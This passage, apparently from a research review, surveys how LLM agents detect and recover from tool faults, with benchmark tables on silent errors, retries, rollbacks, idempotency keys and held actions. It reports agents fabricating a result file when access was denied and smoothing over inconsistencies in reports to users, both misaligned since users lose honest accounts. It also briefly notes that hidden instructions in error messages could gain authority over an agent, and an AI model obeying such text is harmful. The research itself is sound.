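Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their monitor on ToolMaze, a benchmark built by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*. ToolMaze has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four types of fault, which are either explicit or silent and either one-time or permanent.

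The tasks have four levels of complexity. The simplest are a single chain of steps with no alternatives. Others offer substitutes for one tool, alternative routes of several tools each, or several such choices in one task. The researchers listed every valid route in advance. If a task offers several routes, the fault occurs on whichever one the agent tries, so an agent can't avoid it by luck. A retry fixes a one-time fault, but a permanent one requires a different route. If no other route exists, the agent should stop and report the problem.

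Nine models from 2026 attempted the tasks with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four of these models completed, with the result for the standard prompt before the arrow and the result for the warning prompt after it.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, one-time | Silent, one-time | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
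| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 → 48.8 | 3.3 → 9.5 | 2.3 → 6.0 |

Silent faults were far more damaging here than in Kraishan's tasks, presumably because the agent needed the affected result to finish. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents responded correctly to a fault, whether or not they finished the task. With the warning prompt, agents responded correctly to 81% of one-time explicit faults but only about 28% of one-time silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for explicit faults and about 18% for silent ones. Averaged over one-time and permanent faults, the rate was 37 points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones.

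The warning prompt worked much better than Kraishan's instruction, for several possible reasons. It listed checks for missing fields, values that didn't make sense and values of the wrong type. It also mentioned that other combinations of tools might work and allowed the agent to stop. And many of ToolMaze's silent faults were blatant, such as a physically impossible value or an irrelevant response.

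The strongest models also gained the most from the warning. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as badly on silent faults as much weaker models. On one-time silent faults, the warning added 22 points for Claude and 36.5 for Gemini, but nothing for MiniMax-M2.7. As with Bang and colleagues' computer-use agents, strong models seem to have an ability they don't use unless told to. Even so, Gemini completed far fewer tasks with a silent fault than without one.

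Model size alone does little to improve how agents respond to faults. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an 18-point increase in tasks completed without a fault but only a 5-point increase in correct responses to faults. However, six models from different developers are too few to establish a trend.

### Stronger models and recoverable faults

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating Kraishan's test on stronger models, using nine workflows from online retail. In each of 167 cases, the agent takes over a recorded run immediately after a tool result, which is correct, silently wrong or replaced by an obvious failure. A silently wrong result might give "blockchain" as the main interest of a user who mostly watches local football. Every model therefore faces the same error with the same history. The agent can always recover,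 because calling the tool again returns the right value.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Range of all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the correct value | 76.5% | 71.6% | 71.6–82.7% |
| Success after an explicit fault | 50.7% | 52.6% | 50.7–56.4% |
| Success after a silent fault | 40.3% | 36.3% | 27.7–40.3% |
| Noticed the explicit fault | 57.9% | 59.4% | 46.8–59.4% |
| Noticed the silent fault | 33.6% | 28.0% | 20.8–33.6% |

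An agent counted as noticing a fault only if it identified the problem and acted on it. This is stricter than Kraishan's measure, so the lower rates don't mean that these models are worse at noticing faults than Claude Haiku 4.5. The two strongest models noticed the most silent faults, but their lead was small, and they still missed about two-thirds of them.

Agents noticed 34% of wrong numbers but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. The misread date is more like a wrong category than a wrong number, since 8 July looks odd only when compared with the customer's plans.

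Agents often failed even after noticing a silent fault. Those that didn't call the affected tool again succeeded in 39% of cases, compared with 66% for those that did. Some obtained the correct value and then lost it. One agent reconstructed the right timestamps, then redefined the period it was supposed to examine and picked the wrong comment.

Zhang and colleagues then had three models question every tool result before using it. All three noticed more silent faults and called tools again more often, with GLM-5.2 doing so more than three times as often. But success rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all.

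Strong models have less trouble with explicit faults when the fault leaves a way to finish. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents created issues and reports in GitLab, a code-hosting service, while the harness caused mostly explicit faults and handled some retries itself. In the later experiments, agents based on Claude and OpenAI's Sol completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, so recovery advice could not improve their completion rate on those cases. Woo and colleagues raised smaller open models' success on explicit faults in ToolMaze by repeating the error in a new message with a sentence of advice. The same method brought no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks.

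### When the result gives nothing away

An agent cannot detect some silent faults from the result alone. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied services that ignore part of a request. Suppose an agent asks a catalog how many liver samples come from women. The true answer is 30, but the service ignores the condition about women and returns 100, the number of all liver samples. That number looks plausible, and asking again gives the same answer. The researchers found at least one fault of this general kind in 11 of the 15 public research services they tested.

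More queries can expose the fault. The number of liver samples from women plus the number not from women must equal the total number of liver samples, but here the service returns 100 for all three.

In their main experiment, ten models answered counting questions of this kind. In one version, the model was prompted to run this check itself. In another, the harness ran the check and attached a warning. In a third, called SilentGuard, the harness withheld any count that failed the check. Every column of the table except the last gives the percentage of wrong answers when there was a fault.

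| Model | No help | Model runs the check | Warning | Harness withholds | Correct on fault-free tasks when the model runs the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0 | 56.2 | 70.1 | 1.7 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 6.9 | 63.2 | 1.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 3.9 | 53.9 | 0.2 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 29.2 |

General advice did not help the open models. With a caution, 73.3% of their answers were wrong, and with a checklist, 72.3% were. The GPT-5.6 models almost stopped giving wrong answers when they ran the check themselves, but they answered only 20% of fault-free tasks correctly, down from 92% without help. They seem to have mostly refused to give a number.

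The open models' main problem was failing to act on warnings. A second model that saw the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault. When it could only advise, the agents reported the suspect count anyway in 77.4% of the flagged runs. After a warning from the harness, their stated confidence dropped from 1.00 to 0.43, but most still gave the number. Wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2% when the agents were also allowed to answer that the count "cannot be determined".

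SilentGuard gets its low error rate by having the agent give no answer. With a fault present, the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six new types of fault, 24.5% of the counts were still wrong because some faults pass the check. The GPT-5.6 results come from a company's internal platform, and Dip and colleagues can't release the logs.

### What the results mean for each view

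Self-correction is a reasonable choice for explicit faults, since agents notice most of them. When a fault is silent, a strong model may catch a value that contradicts its context, especially if told what to look for, but it can't notice a fault that only a further query would expose. These experiments apply only indirectly to the misread date, which is the agent's own error rather than a tool's. *CUA-Recovery* did test inherited mistakes of that sort, and agents noticed at most 44% of them.

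An external checker helps most when it can obtain evidence that the agent doesn't have and block bad results. Dip and colleagues used a second model as the checker. Without extra queries to gather evidence, it left about 71% of answers wrong, whether it advised the agent or blocked its results. Panthi and Abdelfattah found that programs used as checkers can also miss faults inside plausible text.

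A silent fault doesn't trigger a rollback, but repeating a call can still fix an unnoticed one-time fault. When Dip and colleagues' harness made every ToolMaze call twice and used the second result, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with a one-time silent fault, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. However, the harness also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

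Users can catch errors that an agent misses, provided they can see evidence of them. Kraishan found that agents sometimes smoothed over inconsistencies when reporting to users, which removes the evidence users would need.

### A test of whether stronger models close the gap

The strongest models in these silent-fault tests are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests offer few comparisons between successive models from one developer. *RITE* includes Qwen3.5-35B and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B. The newer model noticed slightly more silent faults (24.8% against 21.1%) but did not complete more tasks after one (33.5% against 34.0%). A better experiment would have several generations of one developer's strongest models take over the same recorded runs, as in *RITE*. It would include three kinds of wrong values: some that contradict the context, some that one more tool call would expose,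 and some that no available evidence can expose. If a model flags many values of the third kind, it is flagging values indiscriminately rather than detecting errors.

The experiment should also include correct results, to count false alarms, and record what agents do as well as what they write. One useful measure is the detection rate for silent faults minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the same difference for explicit faults. In Kraishan's data, this ratio is 32.0/64.5, or about 0.5. If stronger models are closing the gap without being told to check, the ratio should rise toward 1 with each generation for the two detectable kinds. If it rises only when agents are told to check, the harness still has to include that instruction. If it doesn't rise at all, silent faults will still need an external checker.

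Studies of fault detection should also score final answers, because Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more faults when told to check but completed no more tasks. They would also need larger samples. Reliably distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 70% one takes about 350 independent runs per model for each kind of fault, and Kraishan had at most 48 corruption runs for each DeepSeek and Qwen model.

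## Should a failed attempt stay in the agent's context?

When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the context and query the model again. A harness could also delete both, or replace them with a short note. A rollback raises the same question about the steps it discards.

Yichao Ji of Manus, which makes an AI agent of the same name, argued in 2025 that failed actions should stay in the agent's context. As Woo and colleagues summarize his view, a model that sees a failed action has evidence that the action doesn't work and stops repeating it. Ji also wants new text added only at the end of the context, because the system can then reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged part. If a passage is deleted, the system must recompute everything after it.

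Others would remove the failed attempt, because a model tends to continue its own errors (self-conditioning). Zhanfu Yang argues for this in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), which *Feedback That Backfires* summarizes. Yang fitted a model to results on software bugs and estimated that the error rate after a failed attempt is 7.1 times the rate in a clean context. Treating three attempts as independent would overstate the chance that at least one succeeds by 17.4 percentage points. The 7.1-fold difference may partly reflect harder tasks, because first attempts fail more often on those.

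Both sides accept that the record of a failure changes what the model does next. They disagree about the direction.

### The chance of repeating a failed call

*Feedback That Backfires* measured the direction in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Let C be the context before an attempt, a the call that fails and o the error message. The corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o)

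G is positive if the record makes the model less likely to repeat the failed call, as Ji expects, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely. The tasks took place in a simulated office with 12 tools. Each failing call was a correct call with one mistake added, such as a missing argument, so all the models faced the same mistakes.

G was negative for every model. On average, the odds of each token of the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models wrote their most likely tokens, they never produced the exact failed call before the failure, but they did so in 19% of cases on average after it. The rate was 27% to 43% for the three SmolLM2 models and zero for two of the other three.

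To find the cause, the study replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that the runtime had recorded the call. The call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the rise. Neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Quoting the call again inside the error message made a repeat slightly more likely.

Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A bare statement that attempt 1 had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came from removing the call. The model still needs the description to identify what to change.

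One of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, then worked through 24 tasks on its own.

| What the harness did after a failure | Failed actions that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced both with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
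| Deleted both | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Kept both and blocked exact repeats | 8% | 12% | 42% |

Deleting the failed attempt, Yang's remedy, led to the most repetition. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the same context produced the same call. Random sampling would have given it some chance of trying something else. A retry therefore needs either randomness or something new in the context, and the failed call is a poor thing to add for models this small.

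The description halved the repeats, but the model completed 8 tasks instead of 10, a difference that could be chance. Many of its failures were unrelated to repetition. For example, in 18% of its actions it wrote prose where the harness required a call.

Woo and colleagues calculated the same gain for most of their models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found the opposite sign. The gain averaged +0.45 per token for the smaller models and +0.52 for the larger ones, and the record made a repeat more likely in only about 12% of cases. The reversal may be due to model size, but it may also be due to the kinds of calls that failed. The tiny models were already unlikely to make the faulty call without the record, so its probability had little room to fall. Many of the failed calls in Woo and colleagues' study were sensible requests that met a temporary fault or a refusal, so their probability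 had more room to fall.

### One error in five forms

Ji assumes that the agent should not repeat the action, but whether it should depends on the error. Woo and colleagues used three kinds of error, each with its own correct response. After a temporary error, the agent should repeat the call. After a fixable one, it should change the value named in the error message. After an unrecoverable one, such as denied access, it should stop and tell the user.

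Suppose the airline's agent searches for flights on 7 August and the tool returns "503 Service Unavailable". For a temporary error like this, the advice is "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." Three of the forms put this advice at the end of a longer note, after "Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called search_flights with date=2026-08-07 and it failed with: 503 Service Unavailable".

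| Form | Failed call and its result | Where the model finds the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Stay, and the result reads "503 Service Unavailable" | Nowhere |
| Advice in the result | Stay, and the result reads "503 Service Unavailable", then the advice | At the end of the tool result |
| Removed, note in the request | Gone | In the note, at the end of the customer's own message |
| Kept, note in a new message | Stay, and the result reads "503 Service Unavailable" | In the note, as a new user message after the failure |
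| Removed, note in a new message | Gone | In the note, as a new user message |

An initial experiment used 60 invented scenarios and six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. When the failed exchange stayed in the context unchanged, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. The visible failure discouraged repetition, as Ji predicts, but repeating the call was the right response to these errors. A note with advice in the tool result raised Qwen3-8B's rate only to 8%. When the failed exchange was removed and the note was in the request, all six models repeated the call every time.

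Removing the failed exchange encouraged the agent to make another call even when it should have stopped. When the note that replaced the exchange contained no advice, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an unrecoverable error in only 30% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 60%. Both had always stopped when the exchange was left unchanged, and adding advice to the note restored both to 100%.

The main comparison covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and 60 new scenarios. After an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the unchanged form. It stopped in 2% when the failed exchange was removed and the note was in the request, and in 100% when the exchange was kept and the note was in a new message.

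Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases when the exchange stayed in context and the note came in a new message, but it never stopped in either form that removed the exchange. However, removal can't fully explain its failure to stop, because it stopped in only 2% of cases with the unchanged form in the first experiment.

In follow-up tests, this model still stopped in 0 of 60 cases when the prompt added "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 41 of 60 cases when the context held two of its own failed exchanges, in 58 with three, and in 59 with one failed exchange followed by a new user message. This is the best support for Ji's position in these experiments, because the record of its own failures influenced the model when a description and a direct order did not.

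The advantage of keeping a failed exchange in context is largely specific to Llama. Across all models, keeping the exchange and adding a message scored 3.9 points higher in the smaller group and 5.3 points higher in the larger group than removing the exchange and putting the note in the request. Without the two Llama models, the differences are −0.1 and −0.2 points.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in six recorded sessions of a coding agent. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right action in 57.8% of cases with the failed exchange kept and 45.6% with it removed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could be chance. Keeping the exchange may help in a long session because it contains details that the note leaves out. But if responses that add other calls to the right one don't count as correct, Qwen3.6-27B's advantage shrinks to 6.7 points, which could also be chance.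 With both models, keeping the exchange and adding the note scored 34.4 points higher than leaving the context unchanged, so adding the note mattered far more than whether the exchange was kept.

Keeping the failed exchange also didn't save computation at the step after the failure. In the real sessions, the system recomputed a median of 1,081 tokens with the exchange kept and 965 with it removed. Any saving would have to come later in the run, which nobody measured.

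### From the next action to the finished task

Woo and colleagues then modified an inference engine, the software that runs a model, to keep the failed exchange in the context and add a message with advice. The engine had to detect each error and choose the advice itself. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion. The failed exchange stayed in the context with or without the added message, so these gains are evidence for adding a message but don't show whether removing the exchange would help.

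Much of the gain came from one-time faults, where Qwen3-8B went from 3% to 43%. After a permanent fault, ToolMaze counted a run as a pass if the agent stopped, whether or not it had completed the original task. The engine's rules gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and the wrong advice for 3.9%. Another program, given the type of every fault, scored 17 to 19 points higher even though it put its advice in the tool result, so accurate information about the fault can evidently make up for a weaker position in the context.

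The engine's help made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks with explicit and silent faults. On explicit faults, scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. These tasks are scored on the final state after many turns, which one better step may not change. The engine also produced no advice about missing tools and could not detect silent faults.

In a small test, a note made a coding agent more likely to report a problem it could not get around. Two Qwen3 models each attempted six tasks in which a data service refused access. With the note, they reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, they reported the problem in only 7 runs, and in the other 5 they wrote a result file that they must have made up.

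### A wrong step in the model's own reasoning

Unlike a failed call, a wrong step in a reasoning trace doesn't come with an error message, so it looks like any other step. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abandon such a step. They took a model's sound reasoning on a math or logic problem, inserted a false claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 as one of its thoughts, and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the problems on which the model failed to correct the claim, 30 for each combination of model and subject.

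Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning and to find and correct any wrong intermediate result. In some conditions, the context also contained an exact copy of the claim, labeled as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, in percent.

| Model and subject | Claim only in its own reasoning | Copy as user message | Copy as tool result | Copy as memory |
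|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, math | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, math | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, math | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

The labels produced reliable gains of 23 to 93 points in 10 of 12 such combinations. The wrong claim stayed in the model's reasoning throughout, so this tested relabeling a copy rather than removing an error. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gains. For Qwen2.5-72B, a second copy inside the reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points, while the copy labeled as memory raised it by 53. A general warning in the prompt that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

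Chen and colleagues suggest that training gives models much practice in responding to claims from users and tools, but little in rejecting their own thoughts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim in every trial, with or without a copy, but it had only 10 to 13 trials per condition. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

Rejecting the claim did not reliably improve the answer. Qwen2.5-72B got 77% of the final answers right with the claim only in its reasoning and 80% with the copy in memory. For Llama-3.3-70B on math, the figures were 70% and 57%, a drop that could be due to chance. Agents that named the error sometimes committed to a new wrong value.

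In a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved, a false claim in its own reasoning ended up in the final answer about 83% of the time. When the same claim came from a user, a tool or memory, it did so at most 3.3% of the time. This strong anchoring is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where 77% of answers were right. The instruction to look for mistakes may explain the difference.

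Labels can also be abused. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the false claim in 70% of cases, up from 3.3%, when the prompt told it to treat the memory entry as true and not to verify it. A harness that copies an error message into a user message also gives more authority to any instructions hidden in the error. Woo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

### Why a trace is both evidence and anchor

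A trace preserves evidence that appears nowhere else in the context, such as which options the agent ruled out and how it read an ambiguous message. But it also contains the agent's conclusions, which anchor the model because nothing marks them as less certain than the facts. If the airline's agent misread a date and wrote "7/8 is 8 July", an engineer can use that sentence to find the error, but the agent is likely to treat it as settled and search for July flights.

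A written trace also may not show what caused an action. The model chooses the action based on its whole context, and the stated reason is only one part of that context. Training usually rewards likely text or good results, and neither requires the stated reason to match the computation behind the choice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, that found mismatches between the reasons given in a trace and what the answer depends on. The paper extends this finding to reasoning models.

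In Chen and colleagues' data, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the false claim in only 3% of cases when it saw the claim again as a tool result, but it gave the right final answer in 87%. In most of these traces, the model never corrected the wrong step, but its answer evidently didn't depend on that step. Someone who read only the traces would have diagnosed a reasoning failure that didn't affect the result.

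Anyone diagnosing a failed run should therefore separate the log from the agent's explanations. The harness's records of calls, arguments and results show what happened. The agent's stated reasons are hypotheses that an engineer can test by changing one thing and rerunning the agent. Suppose the agent wrote that it chose the July date because the booking system uses the American date format. The engineer can switch the system to the British format and run the agent again several times. If it chooses 8 July just as often, the format was probably not the cause.

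### A short account instead of the full attempt

A short account of the failed attempt might preserve the evidence without anchoring the agent to its first answer. For the flight change, it could read: "Searched for 8 July. The customer wrote 7/8 and has a British phone number, so she may mean 7 August." It would leave out the July fares, the chosen flight and the reasoning that led to them.

Some evidence favors removing the failed attempt but keeping a note about it. AgentRewind completed far more tasks when it carried a note back to the restored state than when it went back without one, and Yu and colleagues also keep lessons after a rollback. In Woo and colleagues' invented scenarios, models outside the Llama family did about as well with a note alone as with both the note and the failed exchange.

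There are three reasons to be cautious about replacing a failed attempt with an account of it. The Llama models stopped only when their own failed call was in the context. An account can omit a detail the repair depends on, such as the exact value that caused the error. And if the model writes the account, it can include its own mistake, as in "There are no suitable flights on the customer's date, 8 July."

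None of these experiments tests the compromise directly. *Feedback That Backfires* removed failed calls, as did Woo and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues left the faulty reasoning in place. A direct test would repeatedly restore an agent, its files and its tools to the same state after a failure, then continue in four ways.

| | No account | Short account |
|---|---|---|
| **Full attempt stays** | Ji's approach | Both |
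| **Full attempt removed** | Yang's approach | The compromise |

If the compromise is right, it should beat Yang's approach, because the account carries useful evidence, and the version with both, because the full attempt does harm. If the version with both wins, the full attempt contains something the account misses. A fifth condition could keep the failed call and its error but remove the reasoning, to show whether the model is anchored by the reasoning or by the call and error.

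The account should have the same wording wherever it appears, and a separate set of runs should use accounts that contain a mistake. The tasks should include some errors after which the agent should repeat the call and some after which it should not. Otherwise, the form that most discourages repetition will score best. The tasks should also include silent mistakes like the misread date. The test should measure whether the agent finishes the task, because an agent can repeat fewer calls and name more errors without finishing more tasks.

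Such a test would need many more tasks than the 24 that Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted. If two approaches lead to different outcomes on 20% of tasks, a test needs about 630 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them.

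## What restoring a saved state leaves unrepaired

Removing a failed attempt from an agent's context doesn't undo what the attempt did in the world. A rollback doesn't undo it either if the attempt reached an outside service, for example by sending a message, making a payment or deleting a record. The restored agent may also follow the same wrong plan again. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have happened in more than half of their failed runs.

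The two problems can combine. Suppose the airline notices after step 9 that the customer has paid for the wrong day and restores the agent to step 1. The charge stays on her card. If the agent reads "7/8" as 8 July again, it buys the same wrong flight a second time.

### A payment that times out

Restoring a checkpoint can do harm even when the agent's plan is right. Suppose the agent has the correct date, 7 August, and the new flight costs £60 more. At step 9, the harness sends the charge to a payment service and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The harness treats the step as failed and restores the checkpoint from just before that step. The agent's context now shows no payment, so the agent makes the £60 charge again. If the first request went through, the customer has paid £120.

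A timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. There are three possible explanations:

- The request never reached the service, so there is no charge.
- The service charged the card, but its reply got lost.
- The request is still in a queue, and the service will charge the card later.

Paying again is right only in the first case. The advice that a retry "is expected to succeed", which helped agents after temporary errors, could therefore cost the customer £60. Woo and colleagues warn against repeating a call unless it is safe to do so.

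An agent that still has a record of the first request can look up the customer's recent charges before it pays again. This reveals a charge whose reply got lost, but not one still in the queue. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose the agent always finishes the task within time T if the first request never arrived, and a new charge takes time λ to appear in the list. A queued request that goes through more than T + λ after the timeout looks the same as a lost one until then, so the agent pays again. If T is 5 minutes and λ is 2 minutes, the customer is charged twice whenever the first charge goes through more than 7 minutes after the timeout.

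If the service guarantees that it handles every request within time Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. Few services publish such a limit.

### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, like setting a ticket's status to "closed". Charging a card is not idempotent, but an idempotency key can make it so:

1. Before the first request, the agent or the harness creates a unique label for this payment, such as "booking-4417-fare".
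2. It sends the label along with the charge.
3. The service charges the card and stores the label with the result.
4. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result without charging the card again.

This works in all three cases, because only one of the copies can charge the card.

The key has to stay the same across retries, but a language model writes each request anew. Wang and colleagues point out that a retry may differ from the original in content and form, so a key derived from the original may not match. If a harness computes the key from the request's text, a retry that changes "Fare difference, 7 Aug" to "Flight change fee" produces a second key and a second charge. If the model chooses the key, it may choose a new one for the retry, such as "booking-4417-fare-retry1". A rollback increases this risk because it can remove the first key from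 the agent's context.

The harness should therefore create the key and store it, along with a log of everything the harness has sent, outside the state that a restore overwrites. Otherwise, an attacker who can trigger restores could make an agent repeat its actions.

An idempotency key prevents a second payment but doesn't correct a payment that was wrong. If the restored agent changes the date from 8 July to 7 August, the price will probably differ, and services such as Stripe reject a key that is reused with different payment details. The agent needs a new key for the new charge and a refund of the original charge.

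### Duplicate actions in nine models

Li measured how often agents repeat an action that has already taken effect. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. In one task, the agent bills two or three customers and then notifies the finance department. Each task includes an instruction to do everything exactly once. LIMBO causes one of 12 faults at a chosen call, and a program then compares a hidden ledger of completed actions with what the task required.

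Li ran 25,930 trials with nine models, using a minimal harness and three production ones. The table gives the percentage of minimal-harness runs with a duplicate action. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the planned runs. The first column of figures combines lost replies, misleading server errors and batches that stopped halfway.

| Model | A check shows what happened | Request still in the queue | Network delivers the request twice |
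|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |

The strongest models usually checked what had happened before they retried. This protected them when a check could show the outcome, but not when the request was still queued. GPT-6 Sol handled queued requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models may be getting more cautious. They show no such improvement when the network delivers a request twice, because the agent sees only an ordinary success.

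All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a queued request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose listings update late. For example, suppose an email goes out 90 seconds after the request but doesn't appear in the "Sent" folder until 210 seconds. An agent that gets a timeout after 30 seconds and then waits 2 minutes will check the folder at 150 seconds, find nothing and send the email again.

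Li then let every service accept keys, without telling the agents to use them. The four models tested attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for queued requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. Agents repeated a queued request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats caused a duplicate. Repeats did cause duplicates in 68% of the 56 cases where the first attempt had no key, and in both cases where the agent made up a new key.

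The main drawback of keys is that the service has to support them. In LIMBO's original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. Waiting is an alternative if the longest possible delay is short and known. When the delay was always 90 seconds, a harness that waited 2 minutes before checking got 99% of runs right, and runs took 3.8 simulated minutes instead of 2.9. When delays ranged up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour got 84% right and took 50 minutes per run. A harness that attached keys automatically got 94% right and took 1.5 minutes per run.

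The choice of harness made little difference except when Li added automatic retries that the model could not see. The share of runs in which every action was done exactly once then fell from 72% to 50%.

These agents kept their context after the fault, so the experiment covers retries rather than restores. A restored agent may have no record of sending a request, and would presumably cause more duplicates unless the harness supplied the old key. Without the instruction to act exactly once, duplicates from queued requests rose from 58% to 71% in the six models Li compared.

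### Sorting actions by what can undo them

A harness can treat actions differently if it knows which ones a restore leaves in place. For the flight change, the classification might look like this:

| Action | What remains after a restore | Safe to repeat? | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Nothing | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Cancel the old seat | A free seat that others can book | Yes | Rebooking, if the seat is still free |
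| Charge the card | The charge | Only with the same key | A refund |
| Send the confirmation | The email, which the customer may have acted on | No | A correction |

The table also suggests that the airline's agent should secure the new seat and the payment before it cancels the old seat. It now cancels the old seat before it charges the card, so a failed payment could leave the customer without any seat.

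The harness has to enforce the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions, because the models in Li's tests did not clearly make it on their own. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This approach requires classifying every tool and keeping the list current. A tool's name is not enough to classify it, because the same call can delete a test database or a live one, depending on its argument. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets a service label a tool as idempotent or destructive, but these labels are only advisory.

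### Holding outward actions until the end

Another remedy is to let the agent prepare irreversible actions without carrying them out. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this:

1. The agent changes a shadow copy of its files instead of the originals.
2. Messages, requests to other services and similar actions go into an outbox.
3. The system records which earlier results led to each file change and each outgoing action.
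4. When the task is ready, the system checks all the changes and actions together against its rules and the agent's permissions.
5. If they pass, the system applies the file changes and releases the outbox, with an idempotency key for each action. If they fail, it discards everything.

After a crash, Cordon does not resend an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

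The main test used DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 workflows that Chen and colleagues designed to end in a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, all 45 harmful actions went through. Imitations of existing defenses stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a cleanup command stayed within the folder it was allowed to change, but Cordon blocked it because it would have deleted too many files at once.

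These are violations of rules that Cordon already had, and a ticket for 8 July might break none of them.

Cordon slowed workflows moderately when someone approved every flagged action, from an average of 25.6 seconds to 31.4 seconds. When every flagged action was refused, the average was 23.6 seconds because those runs ended early. On samples of ordinary tasks from τ-bench and Terminal-Bench, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

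Holding actions also has a drawback that these tests did not measure, because some steps depend on the result of an earlier outward action. The airline's agent cannot hold back its message at step 7, because it needs the customer's answer. It may also need the payment to go through before it can get a ticket number for the confirmation. The airline would have to split the change into several held stages, and the seat could sell out while the agent waits.

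### Compensating afterwards

If an action has already taken effect outside the system, the remaining option is compensation. Databases have used this approach for long-running operations since the 1980s. Each step has a matching action that offsets it, and after a failure the system runs the matching actions for the steps it has completed.

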